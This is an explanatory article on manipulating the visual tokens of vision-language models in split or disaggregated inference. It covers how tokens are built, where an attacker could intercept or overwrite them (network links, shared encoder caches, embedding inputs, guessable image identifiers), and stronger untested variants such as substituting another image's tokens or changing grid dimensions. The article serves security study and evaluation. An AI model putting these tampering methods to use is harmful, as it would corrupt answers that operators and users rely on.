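# Attacks on the Visual Tokens of Vision-Language Models: Access, Methods and Measured Damage

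## How an image becomes a sequence of visual tokens

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its language component works on sequences of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, so the model first has to turn the image into vectors of the same kind, called visual tokens.

An attacker with access to the visual tokens can degrade a model's answers without changing the image or the question. In *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models, in a setting where one machine computes the tokens and sends them to another. They moved tokens around, set them to zero, added noise or reversed their sign. Their main results come from altering 10% of the tokens, and further runs increased that share in steps to 100%. Accuracy sometimes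 barely changed, but in the worst case it fell by 88 percentage points. Understanding why the results vary so much requires knowing what a language model does with the tokens it receives.

The six models belong to two families with public weights, Qwen2.5-VL from Alibaba and InternVL3.5 from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The smallest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B (about 3 billion parameters), is the running example below.

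### From pixels to the matrix V

The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model that resizes each side of an image to a multiple of 28 pixels and cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. A photograph of a receipt that measures 980 pixels on each side needs no resizing and gives 70 rows of 70 patches, or 4,900 in total. Each patch becomes a vector of 1,280 numbers and enters the vision encoder, a network of 32 layers in which the vectors exchange information through attention. In 28 of the layers, this exchange is limited to windows of at most 8 × 8 patches, while in the other four it covers the whole image. Each vector that leaves the encoder therefore contains information from other patches as well as its own.

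The projector, a small network, then maps the encoder's output into the space of the language model's word vectors. It joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end into 5,120 numbers and passes them through two layers that output 2,048. Four patches cover 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the receipt becomes 35 × 35 = 1,225 visual tokens. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (Santillana, 2026) reports a similar figure, 787 source pixels per token, for a small security language model attached to the encoder of Qwen2-VL, the predecessor model.

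Zhang and colleagues write the result as a matrix V with one row per token and d columns. For the receipt, V has 1,225 rows and d is 2,048. This width matches the size they report elsewhere, if they count in binary megabytes of 1,048,576 bytes. On OCRBench, a benchmark for reading text in images, they report an average of 1,225 visual tokens for the 3B model and a size of 4.8 MB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number. Multiplying 1,225 × 2,048 × 2 gives 5,017,600 bytes, which is 4.8 binary megabytes or 5.0 decimal megabytes. The other candidate widths do not fit, since 1,280, the width inside the encoder, would give 3.0 binary megabytes, and 3,584, the width in the 7B model, would give 8.4.

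The configuration file published with the model's weights on Hugging Face confirms the width of 2,048, the 14-pixel patches and the two-by-two merging of patches. It lists the inner width of the language model's feed-forward layers as 11,008, while the technical report lists 4,864, but this width doesn't affect the size of a visual token.

Software puts the user's question into a template that has a run of placeholders where the image belongs. In Qwen2.5-VL, the placeholder is entry 151,655 of the vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each piece of text, then puts the rows of V into the placeholder slots in order. The language model then handles each row of V exactly as it handles the vector of a word. A row carries no label that ties it to a slot, so its position in the sequence is the only record of where it belongs.

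### Attention and position

The language model of Qwen2.5-VL-3B has 36 layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. The feed-forward step processes each position separately, so information can move from the image positions to the answer positions only through attention.

For the input vector xᵢ at position i, attention computes a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_q xᵢ + b_q,  kᵢ = W_k xᵢ + b_k,  uᵢ = W_u xᵢ + b_u

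The W's are learned matrices and the b's learned constant vectors, the biases. (The value gets the letter u because v already stands for a visual token.) One can think of the query as a search term, the key as the label on a file and the value as the file's contents. Position i then scores each position j by the dot product of query and key, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

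sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_h,  aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ),  outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ uⱼ

Here d_h is the length of a query, 128 in this model. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Because of the exponential, even small differences in score change the weights noticeably. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each layer runs 16 of these computations, called heads, in parallel, with 16 sets of queries sharing 2 sets of keys and values.

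The biases are the only part of a query, key or value that stays the same when the input shrinks to zero or changes sign. Neither the architecture table in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* nor the configuration file lists them. The first *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes biases in the query, key and value layer. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open language models, finds them enabled in the Qwen2 code and quotes the Qwen3 report on their removal. Qwen2.5 falls between Qwen2 and Qwen3, so it very probably has them.

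The formulas above do not depend on a token's position. Rotary encoding adds this information by grouping the 128 numbers of each query and key into 64 pairs and rotating each pair, as a two-dimensional vector, by an angle proportional to the token's position index. The angle per position, θ, differs from pair to pair. If a query at index p rotates by pθ and a key at index r by rθ, position affects their dot product only through the difference (r − p)θ, so the score reflects how far apart the two tokens are. The rotation applies only to queries and keys, and leaves the values and the token's own vector unchanged.

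Text needs only one position index, but an image has two dimensions. Qwen2.5-VL gives every token three indices, for time, height and width. A text token has the same number in all three, which reduces the scheme to ordinary rotary encoding. The tokens of a still image share one time index and take their height and width indices from their row and column. The configuration file divides the 64 pairs into groups of 16, 24 and 24, apparently for time, height and width in that order. On the receipt, a token's right-hand neighbour is one step away in width, and the one below is one step away in height. If the model numbered the tokens row by row with a single index, the neighbour below would be 35 steps away.

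The language model thus assigns position by slot. It is less clear whether a visual token also contains information about its original position in the image. The Qwen encoder has its own two-dimensional rotary encoding, which also acts on queries and keys and adds nothing to the vectors themselves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, suggest that Qwen2.5-VL may for this reason turn a uniformly coloured image into identical visual tokens. This is mathematically plausible, because a weighted average of equal values is the same whatever the weights. In an ordinary photograph the values differ, and a token could gain information about its position from its surroundings, such as the edge of the paper or the sky above a roof.

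The same study starts from another property of these models, the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The image usually precedes the question in the prompt, so the visual tokens pass through all 36 layers without access to the question. The question and answer tokens, which come later, can attend to the visual tokens. An altered visual token can also affect later visual tokens, but not earlier ones.

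### The residual stream and RMSNorm

Each of the 36 layers adds to a token's vector and does not replace it. If h is the vector at one position, a layer computes

h ← h + Attention(RMSNorm(h)),  then  h ← h + FeedForward(RMSNorm(h))

The formula leaves out the other positions, which attention also uses. The running sum h is the residual stream. For a visual token, it starts as the token's row in V. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) explains that normalising the input of each step, rather than the sum itself, leaves a direct path for the original vector to pass through the network unchanged.

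RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation, brings a vector to a standard size before a step reads it:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √( (1/d) Σⱼ xⱼ² + ε )

The square root is the typical size of the vector's entries. The learned gain vector γ scales each entry (⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication), and the small constant ε, 0.000001 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, prevents division by zero.

Now multiply x by a positive number c. The numerator grows by a factor c and so does the root, apart from the tiny ε, and the output stays the same. Multiply x by −1, and the numerator changes sign while the root, built from squares, does not:

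RMSNorm(cx) ≈ RMSNorm(x) for c > 0,  RMSNorm(−x) = −RMSNorm(x)

RMSNorm removes a vector's scale and keeps its direction and sign. With two entries and a gain of 1, the vector (3, −4) has a root mean square of 3.54 and becomes (0.85, −1.13). The vector (30, −40) gives the same output, while (−3, 4) becomes (−0.85, 1.13). Unequal gains tilt the output a little, but in the same way for every positive multiple of x. Scale is not fully removed when a vector's typical entry is around 0.001 or smaller, because ε is no longer negligible, and the zero vector stays zero.

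A visual token's length affects how much the layers change its direction. The attention and feed-forward steps don't use this length, but the sum h keeps it. Suppose a layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to h. The update turns h by 45 degrees if h has length 1, but by less than 6 degrees if h has length 10. Updates therefore barely turn a very long visual token, while a very short one soon consists mostly of updates.

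Santillana added a normalisation at the end of his projector to give visual tokens roughly the same scale as word vectors. He thought they might otherwise dominate the first attention layer or have almost no effect in it. In a model that already normalises the input to that layer, the benefit would have to come through the residual stream instead.

### How InternVL3.5 differs

InternVL3.5 has the same three parts in the same order, but it divides the image into tiles, whose number and arrangement depend on the image's width and height (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *InternVL3.5*). The encoder represents each tile by 1,024 vectors, and a rearrangement known as pixel shuffle packs these into 256 tokens before they reach the language model. The processor settings published with OpenGVLab's *InternVL3_5-8B* also give 256. For the preceding version, *InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025)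 gives a tile size of 448 × 448 pixels. If the size has not changed, each token covers 784 pixels, as in Qwen2.5-VL. The encoder processes each tile as a separate image, so information passes between patches within a tile, but it passes between tiles only inside the language model.

Position encoding is a bigger difference. The architecture section of the InternVL3.5 report does not mention it, so the best guide is InternVL3, where every token has a single index. The index rises by 1 for each text token and by δ for each visual token. The value of δ is constant within an image, and training draws it at random from 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. At the smallest value, the 256 tokens of a tile together raise the index by as much as one text token. Setting δ = 1 gives the ordinary scheme, which *V2PE* (2024), the paper that proposed variable steps, describes as standard in vision-language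 models. For any δ, the index is one-dimensional and does not by itself mark where a row of the image ends. A tile is a grid of 16 × 16 tokens, so with row-by-row numbering a token and the one below it are 16 steps apart.

The language models also differ in how they compute attention. The InternVL3.5 models in the central study build on Qwen3, whose developers dropped the query, key and value biases and added QK-Norm. *ViT-5* (2026) describes QK-Norm as RMSNorm applied to the queries and keys themselves, and *DNT* (2025) gives the normalized query as γ ⊙ √d_h · W_q x / ‖W_q x‖, where ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. When the gains γ are 1, each query and key has length √d_h, so every attention score lies between −√d_h and √d_h. Qwen2.5 has no such limit. Its RMSNorm fixes the size of the input to W_q and W_k, but these matrices can stretch some directions far more than others, so an input vector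 that points in an unusual direction may produce an extreme score.

| Model | Vision encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32 layers, width 1,280 | Qwen2.5, 36 layers, d = 2,048 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | same design | Qwen2.5, 28 layers, d = 3,584 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | same design | Qwen2.5, 80 layers, d = 8,192 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | InternViT-300M | Qwen3-4B |
| InternVL3.5-8B | InternViT-300M | Qwen3-8B |
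| InternVL3.5-38B | InternViT-6B | Qwen3-32B |

The three Qwen models share one encoder design, so a comparison among them is mostly a comparison of language models. In the InternVL family, this is true only of the 4B and 8B models, whose encoders have 0.3 billion parameters. The 38B model has an encoder of 5.5 billion parameters, so if it withstands an attack better than the smaller two, the reason could be its encoder or its language model.

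## What the attacker can reach, know and change

Suppose someone photographs the receipt with a phone and asks for the total. In the system that Zhang and colleagues attack, the phone runs the vision encoder and the projector, and a cloud server runs the language model, which needs far more computing power. Engineers call this split inference. The phone sends the matrix V and the prompt text, including the placeholders, to the server, which combines them and generates the answer.

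The attacker is a man in the middle, someone who can read and replace data travelling between the two machines. The attacker intercepts V, sends on an altered matrix V̂ in its place and leaves the text unchanged, because Zhang and colleagues consider changes to text easier to detect.

The attack is untargeted, which means that it aims to make the output wrong without choosing what the output will be. Formally, the attacker looks for a V̂ such that

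p(yₜ | V̂, text, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ≠ p(yₜ | V, text, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the next piece of the answer and p its probability. Taken literally, this is a very weak condition, since changing the last decimal of a single number could satisfy it. The fall in benchmark accuracy is the real measure of success.

In the study, "black-box" means that the attacker has no access to the model on either machine. The attacker doesn't need it, because moving, zeroing, randomising or negating a vector only requires knowing where the vector begins and ends in the data. A real attacker might know much more. All six models have public weights, and the width of the intercepted vectors is a clue to which model is in use, since it differs among the three Qwen versions. With a copy of the model, an attacker could test alterations in advance and search for one that leads to a particular wrong answer. The black-box results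 are therefore closer to the minimum damage than to the worst case, unless the operator has changed the published weights.

### The shape and the budget

Zhang and colleagues impose two constraints. First, V̂ must have the same shape as V, with L rows (one per visual token) and d columns. Otherwise the rows would not match the placeholders in number or the language model's vectors in length, and inference would fail in a way that reveals the attack.

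vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers, can accept precomputed visual tokens, which it calls image embeddings. According to OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to DoS with incorrect shape of multimodal embedding inputs* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, users could crash the program by submitting embeddings of the wrong size. vLLM checked how many dimensions the array had, but not how long each one was. The flaw was present from version 0.5.5 until the developers fixed it in 0.11.1. An attacker who only wants to stop the service can therefore ignore the shape constraint that applies to attackers seeking a wrong answer. A complete shape check would not stop any of the alterations in the central study, since they all preserve the shape.

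The second constraint is a budget. If I is the set of positions that the attacker alters, then

|I| ≤ ρL, and v̂ᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside I

The token manipulation ratio, ρ, is 0.1 in the main experiments. For the receipt, ρL is 122.5, which the algorithm rounds down, so the attacker alters 122 tokens and the other 1,103 arrive unchanged. The altered tokens make up 0.5 MB of the 5.0 MB that the phone sends, and their squares cover 95,648 of the image's 960,400 pixels. The encoder has already mixed information between patches, so an altered token can affect more than its own square.

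The budget limits how many tokens the attacker can alter, but not how much each one changes. Reversing a token's sign moves it by twice its own length. Adding the Gaussian noise moves it by about 45 times its length, because the formula multiplies the token's length by a random vector with 2,048 entries of typical size 1, and such a vector has a length of about √2,048 ≈ 45.

Zhang and colleagues justify the budget by arguing that more altered tokens are easier to notice. They do not test this against a detector, so there is no evidence that altering 10% of tokens would go unnoticed or that altering 20% would be detected. The kind of change probably affects detection more than the number of altered tokens. A program can find zero vectors with a simple comparison, and vectors 45 times the usual length are almost as easy to find, but reversing a token's sign leaves its length unchanged. An operator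 who monitors answer quality at all would also notice accuracy falling by 88 percentage points.

### What else the same attacker could do

An attacker who can rewrite 122 rows can rewrite all 1,225. The formula allows ρ to go up to 1, and the further experiments go that far, but they apply the same four alterations to more tokens. The study doesn't test substitution, in which the attacker records the tokens of one receipt and sends them in place of another's. This would be a better option for an attacker with so much freedom. A camera with a fixed resolution produces the same shape every time, so the recorded tokens would fit. Each token would be genuine and in its proper order, so a detector that looks for unusual tokens would find nothing, even though the attack would far exceed a 10% budget. The model would presumably give a sensible answer about the wrong receipt, which would let the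 attacker roughly choose the answer without any access to the model.

The attacker could also change the text instead of the visual tokens. The question travels over the same link, and if the answer does too, changing a digit in it is simpler than any operation on vectors. Zhang and colleagues claim that text changes are easier to detect, but they cite a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a model's input. This is little evidence that a changed amount in a reply would be easier to detect.

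An attacker could also get around the budget through Qwen's position scheme. According to vLLM's documentation page *Multimodal Inputs*, embeddings for Qwen2-VL must come with the dimensions of the image grid, which the software uses to work out the position encoding. Qwen2.5-VL also takes its height and width indices from the grid, so a split system has to send these dimensions or let the server infer them, although the study mentions sending only V and the text. The receipt's 1,225 tokens form a 35 × 35 grid, but they would also fill 49 rows of 25. If an attacker changed the dimensions to 49 × 25, all but the first 25 tokens would get the wrong position, even though V itself was unchanged.

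Altering a tenth of the tokens is therefore seldom the obvious choice for an attacker who controls the whole link. It makes more sense for one who can reach the tokens but not the question or the answer, and such an attacker is more likely to be inside a serving system than on a mobile network.

### Getting between the two machines

A properly secured link prevents the attack. The current version of TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, uses authenticated encryption, so the receiver rejects data that someone has altered on the way. Encryption without authentication would not be enough, because with some ciphers, flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data. The usual 16-bit format stores a number's sign in one bit, so an attacker who knew the layout could reverse a token's sign by flipping 2,048 bits, one for each number in the token, without being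 able to read the token.

A man-in-the-middle attacker needs either a link without authenticated encryption or a position where the encryption ends, such as a gateway that decrypts traffic to inspect it. Zhang and colleagues describe the link as particularly vulnerable but do not discuss encryption. Yousefi and Debroy (2026) similarly write in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* that split systems often use unsecured wireless links or intermediate devices. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* that such systems send visual tokens "in the clear", but cite no source.

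There is at least one working counterexample. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) divided text models between a local graphics processor and a rented one in the cloud, and sent the intermediate vectors through SSH tunnels, which encrypt and authenticate all traffic. He did this mostly for practical reasons, because the local machine was behind a router that hid its address and the rented machines' addresses kept changing. One of his two providers sent all SSH traffic through proxy servers in Virginia, although the rented processor was in Texas. A machine in the middle can therefore be an ordinary part of a cloud service, and protection depends on whether the encryption passes through it intact.

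How often real systems leave the link open is unclear. Cunningham's system at least shows that split inference doesn't require it.

### Time and bandwidth

An attack that slowed the service might attract attention, so Zhang and colleagues compared how long the attack takes with how long transmission takes. Sending the 1,225 tokens takes 6,095 ms over 4G and 1,738 ms over 5G, under network settings taken from an earlier paper. Selecting tokens at random takes 0.06 ms. The optimised method, which tries to pick the tokens that matter most, takes 36.27 ms, about 2% of the 5G time.

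The figure for random selection is plausible because an attacker can choose the 122 positions before the transmission begins and alter most kinds of token as they pass. The optimised method needs all of V before it can choose any positions, so the attacker has to hold the data back until the last row arrives. Forwarding it then adds little delay if the attacker is behind the mobile network on a fast connection, but it could take seconds over another slow link, and the comparison does not include that time.

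The optimised method also repeats an attention calculation over all the tokens 30 times, which by a rough count takes a trillion arithmetic operations. The study's experiments ran on a cluster of AMD MI250X graphics processors, and a compromised router would need much longer than 36 ms to run the method.

The transmission times also cast doubt on the phone-to-cloud scenario, because the visual tokens are larger than the picture, even uncompressed. Each token of the 3B model takes 4,096 bytes and covers 784 pixels, which take 2,352 bytes uncompressed. The table's times for the 3B model come from Zhang and colleagues, and the others are scaled from them in proportion to size.

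| Data for the receipt | Size | Time over 5G | Time over 4G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed pixels | 2.9 MB | 1.0 s | 3.5 s |
| Tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.0 MB | 1.7 s | 6.1 s |
| Tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.8 MB | 3.0 s | 10.7 s |
| Tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 20.1 MB | 7.0 s | 24.4 s |

If JPEG compression shrank the pixels to a tenth of their size, the phone could send the image over 5G in about 0.1 seconds. Zhang and colleagues argue that splitting the model saves computation on the device, and it does compared with running the whole model there. Sending the image would save even more, because the phone wouldn't have to run the encoder.

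Privacy is a better reason to send tokens, because the pixels then never leave the phone. Zhou and colleagues tested this protection by training decoders to reconstruct images from visual tokens. Their test images included synthetic document pages with five-character access codes. The decoders recovered 42 of 48 codes from Gemma4's tokens and 46 from Fuyu's. These two models have no vision encoder and pass image patches almost directly to the language model. For three models with an encoder (Qwen3-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-1.5), the decoders usually located the code but could not read any of the 48. An encoder seems to hide small print, at least from this method, but the user's question still goes to the server as text.

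Another reason is reuse, since a system that keeps an image's tokens can answer a second question without running the encoder again. The last reason is that the encoder and the language model benefit from different hardware, which applies mainly in data centres, where bandwidth is plentiful.

### Serving systems and stored tokens

vLLM's *Encoder Disaggregation for Scalable Multimodal Model Serving* explains that when the vision encoder shares a processor with the language model, a request with several images can delay all the others. The developers therefore moved the encoder into a separate service. In tests on four A100 processors with Qwen3-VL-4B, this raised the rate that the system could sustain within its time limits from 6 to 12 requests per second for short prompts with four images. With one image per request, the rate rose only from 23 to 24.

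The feature became available in version 0.11.1, in November 2025. One of the example scripts in vLLM's *Disaggregated Encoder* runs Qwen2.5-VL-3B by default, which is also the example model here. The script sends visual tokens between processes over TCP, the standard internet transport, or through direct memory access between machines. NVIDIA's *Encoder Disaggregation* describes a similar transfer in its Dynamo software, and AWS's *Tutorial* covers the arrangement on Amazon's Trainium chips. Software that sends visual tokens between machines is readily available, but one operator would normally run both halves of such a system on a private network.

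vLLM's *Security* warns that all communication between the machines of a deployment is insecure by default and that operators must put them on an isolated network. It adds that PyTorch Distributed, a library that handles part of this traffic, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks. The page doesn't discuss the transfer of visual tokens separately, but an attacker inside the network might face few obstacles. vLLM's developers decided not to fix one flaw, described in OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*. The flaw is in an older engine, off by default since version 0.8.0, and the entry advises anyone who still runs that engine across several machines to rely on a secure network.

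Stored tokens are probably a more rewarding target than tokens in transit. In the design that vLLM's developers describe, the encoder writes its tokens to remote storage. The machines that run the language model receive the request with a hash of the image instead of its pixels, and use the hash to look up the tokens. The hash is computed from the image, so it doesn't change when someone alters the stored tokens. Without the pixels, these machines also can't recompute the tokens to check them.

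Changes to stored tokens would also last. The developers intend the cache for images that recur, such as logos and product photos, and let different users share the result. Someone who can write to the cache could affect every later question about the same image with a single change, whereas a man in the middle has to alter every request. LMCache's *Encoder caching* shows how to keep the tokens on a local disk, and its example configuration sets aside 16 GiB, enough for the tokens of about 3,400 receipts. A person or program that can write to that disk could perhaps reach the tokens and nothing else in the request, and the methods of the central study would suit such an attacker.

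Zhou and colleagues list other places where visual tokens may be exposed, including logs, plugins and servers that several customers share. Their attacker only wants to read the tokens, so a log is as useful as a cache. But altering a log does not change the answer, because the language model never reads it. A plugin can change the answer only if the tokens pass through it on their way to the model, or if it can write to memory that the model later reads.

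### Interfaces that accept tokens from users

Some servers let users submit visual tokens directly. In vLLM, the operator has to switch this feature on, and the documentation recommends doing so only for trusted users because an array of the wrong shape may crash the engine. According to NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal*, the company's Dynamo software rejects all images and embeddings unless the operator allows them, so that it doesn't process data from untrusted sources by accident.

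On an ordinary server, users who submit altered tokens mainly spoil their own answers. A server that forms the cloud half of a split system faces a different risk, because it has to accept tokens from phones or cameras, and a correct shape proves very little about where they came from. vLLM's security notices have so far dealt with other dangers. The severity rating for the shape flaw assigns a high impact to the service's availability and none to the integrity of its data. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* describes a more serious flaw in the handling of embeddings for text prompts, which could let an attacker corrupt the server's memory and possibly run code on it. An attacker who had taken over the server could write the answers directly. Version 0.11.1 fixed both flaws.

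OSV's entry recommends requiring an API key (a password for programs) as a temporary remedy for the shape flaw, to keep out untrusted users, but the key protects only part of the server. vLLM's security page lists several addresses that need no key, and one of them gives access to the same inference functions as the protected addresses. If the operator has enabled embedding inputs and left this address open, people without a key may also be able to submit tokens. The developers recommend placing vLLM behind another server that blocks such requests.

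An attacker may not need access to an image's tokens to substitute another image's. vLLM lets clients supply their own identifier for an image, which the cache uses instead of the image's fingerprint. Later requests can send just the identifier and leave out the image. The documentation's example, "sku-1234-a", looks like a product number and would be easy to guess. If several clients shared a cache that didn't keep their identifiers separate, one client could store a different image under an identifier that another was about to use, and the second client would get an answer about the wrong image.

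### Reading tokens and altering them

Most of the evidence about these access points concerns reading. Zhou and colleagues recovered images from tokens and, for Gemma4, also from the key-value cache, where the server stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Cunningham found that an attacker could use the vectors his system sent to the cloud to reconstruct about 59% of the tokens in a text prompt when the first two layers ran locally, and about 35% when the first eight did. He notes that a malicious cloud server could return corrupted vectors, but he does not analyze this attack. These results make a leak plausible, but they do not show that an attacker could alter tokens at the same points, because read access does not imply write access.

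Attacks on split inference are older than vision-language models. Cunningham credits Neurosurgeon, a system for image networks, with the idea of dividing a network between a device and the cloud, and cites He and colleagues for showing that an attacker can partly reconstruct the input from the transmitted features. For language models, Zhang and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues (2023) on adversarial attacks and Luo and colleagues (2025) on recovering prompts. The closest precedent for altered visual tokens comes from image classifiers. Yousefi and Debroy study an existing black-box attack in which a generative network produces false features that make the server choose the wrong class. They also added random noise to the features of VGG19, a classifier tested here on 100 classes. Accuracy fell by 0.57 percentage points when the noise affected 30% of the samples, and by 8.29 points in the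 most extreme setting, where it affected half of them. Zhang and colleagues measured far larger falls in benchmark runs on a computing cluster, but they report no attack on a live link.

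## How the damage is measured

Zhang and colleagues measure damage as lost accuracy on four public benchmarks. They ran the six models with the visual tokens intact, then again with each of the four alterations at ten values of ρ from 0.1 to 1.0. This makes 960 combinations of model, benchmark, alteration and ratio.

The scores come from VLMEvalKit, an open-source toolkit that gives a model benchmark questions and grades its responses. An attacked model can give a wrong answer or produce text that contains no answer. Both count as errors, but they are very different kinds of damage, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of the benchmarks.

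### The four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Typical question | Questions | Form of answer | Counts as correct if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | Which company issued this receipt? | 1,000 | Free text | The response contains an accepted answer |
| MMBench | How many apples are in the image? | 1,292 | One of two to four options | The model picks the right option, probably under every ordering |
| HallusionBench | Are the two orange circles the same size? | 951 | Yes or no | The yes or no is right |
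| MathVista | What is the age gap between these two people? | 1,000 | An option, a number or a short text | The extracted answer matches |

OCRBench marks a response correct if the expected text appears anywhere in it. A model that copied out a whole receipt would therefore pass a question asking for the company's name, but a model that guessed would rarely pass.

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 3,217 questions that test 20 abilities, from counting objects to recognising celebrities. About two-fifths of the questions were published with answers, and the answers to the rest were kept secret. Zhang and colleagues probably used the public part, because the accuracies they report correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,292, which is very close to two-fifths of 3,217.

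HallusionBench uses images likely to cause mistakes, such as optical illusions and edited charts. The reported accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 951, so each question is scored separately. The benchmark also has stricter scores that require a model to correctly answer every question about an image or every variant of a question.

MathVista combines images with mathematics. The scores fit the 1,000 questions of its "mini-test", the subset that VLMEvalKit's developers use for their public leaderboard.

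### Finding the answer in a response

Models often answer multiple-choice questions with a sentence instead of the requested letter. The toolkit described in *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) first searches the response for the label or wording of an option. If this fails, it can use a language model to find the option closest in meaning. According to *MME-Survey* (2024), this language model can run on a commercial service or on the user's own hardware.

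The second step is optional. According to OpenCompass's documentation for VLMEvalKit, the toolkit uses exact matching if the user has not supplied a key for a language model. Exact matching works only for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the open questions in MathVista need an extractor.

The method used to extract answers from responses can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that simple matching could extract an answer from only 65% of the responses of VisualGLM-6B, an early model. Adding GPT-4 as an extractor raised the model's measured accuracy from 39.9% to 63.1% on the same responses. They also compared GPT-4 with human readers on about 420 responses that simple matching could not handle, and the two chose the same option in 91.5% of cases.

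These tests used responses from working models. On the garbled text of an attacked model, exact matching would reject a correct answer in an unusual form, while a language model might extract an option from a response that contains none. Liu and colleagues allow for the second error by having GPT-4 return the label "Z" when a response is unlike all the options. Scores also depend on the toolkit's version. OpenCompass' *A Toolkit for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models* records that in August 2025 the developers changed the matching rules to send more responses to the language model, which slightly raised multiple-choice scores.

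### Circular evaluation on MMBench

A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, and many models tend to pick a particular letter, so Liu and colleagues use circular evaluation. The toolkit runs a four-option question four times, moving each option along by one place each time, and gives credit only if the model is right all four times. In their example, a model counts the apples correctly in three of the four orderings and gets no credit.

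VLMEvalKit offers circular evaluation as an option, so using the toolkit doesn't prove that Zhang and colleagues applied it, but their scores suggest they did. When they masked every visual token, the three InternVL models still scored 16% to 19% on MMBench. No question has more than four options, so random guessing would score at least 25% in a single round. Unreadable responses could also push the score below 25%, but the same models still gave readable answers on HallusionBench with every token masked, so circular evaluation is the simpler explanation.

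MMBench's circular scoring counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every round, which makes moderate damage look more severe. For example, if an attack reduces a model's accuracy in each of four rounds from 98% to 90%, and errors in different rounds are independent, the circular score falls from 0.98⁴ = 92% to 0.90⁴ = 66%. That is a loss of 26 points, compared with 8 in a single round. Errors on the same question are not independent, so the actual effect is smaller, but a point lost on MMBench is still not equivalent to a point lost on OCRBench.

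A model can score zero under circular evaluation without producing gibberish. If it answers "A" every time, it is right in exactly one round of each question and scores zero because it has to be right in every round. The early model OpenFlamingo v2 came close to this, with 36.7% in a single round and 2.6% under circular evaluation. The largest fall that Zhang and colleagues report, 88.31 points, must come from the 72B Qwen model on MMBench, because no other unattacked score in the study is that high. After the attack, the model got one question right out of 1,292, and a fixed preference for one letter could produce almost the same score.

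### The no-image score

A model usually gets some questions right without the image, because it can guess likely answers from the text alone and a random guess on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. A model's no-image score is its accuracy with no usable visual information. An attack that only destroys the visual evidence should lower accuracy to about this score.

Zhang and colleagues did not run the models without images, but their results with all the visual tokens masked give an estimate of how the models would perform, because the language model then receives only zero vectors in the image positions.

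| Model, all tokens masked | OCRBench | MMBench | HallusionBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.4% | 13.3% | 46.4% | 15.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1.8% | 17.9% | 55.0% | 23.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.4% | 16.4% | 53.1% | 26.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 2.1% | 19.4% | 54.3% | 28.9% |

The InternVL scores look like those of models that answer without seeing the images. The models read almost nothing on OCRBench, get slightly more than half of the yes-or-no questions right and do somewhat better than guessing on MMBench. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the MMBench questions without images, it scored 2.9% under circular evaluation. That figure is low partly because they had already removed many questions that language models could answer from the text. It is less clear why InternVL3.5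 does so much better. The public questions and answers have been online since 2023, and some may have ended up in its training data.

The two smaller Qwen models differ in that they score zero on HallusionBench's 951 questions. Even a model that always said "yes" would get some of these right, so the toolkit must have found practically no correct yes or no in the responses. Systematically wrong answers are only a theoretical explanation, because a model that can't see the image has no way to be wrong every time. The zero vectors must have disrupted the models' ability to answer as well as removing the visual evidence. The masked rows therefore don't show how these two models would score without an image, and the InternVL rows serve as a rough substitute.

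An experiment that actually withheld the images supports this reading. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the image. Without the image, accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The models were intact, and they usually still gave a definite answer when the researchers allowed "unknown" as a response. Six of the seven never chose it, and the seventh, InternVL3-8B, chose it in 11% of cases.

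Comparing a model's accuracy under attack with its accuracy when given no image can distinguish two kinds of damage. If the attack lowers accuracy to the no-image score, lost visual evidence is enough to explain the drop. If accuracy falls far below that score, the answers are probably missing or unusable.

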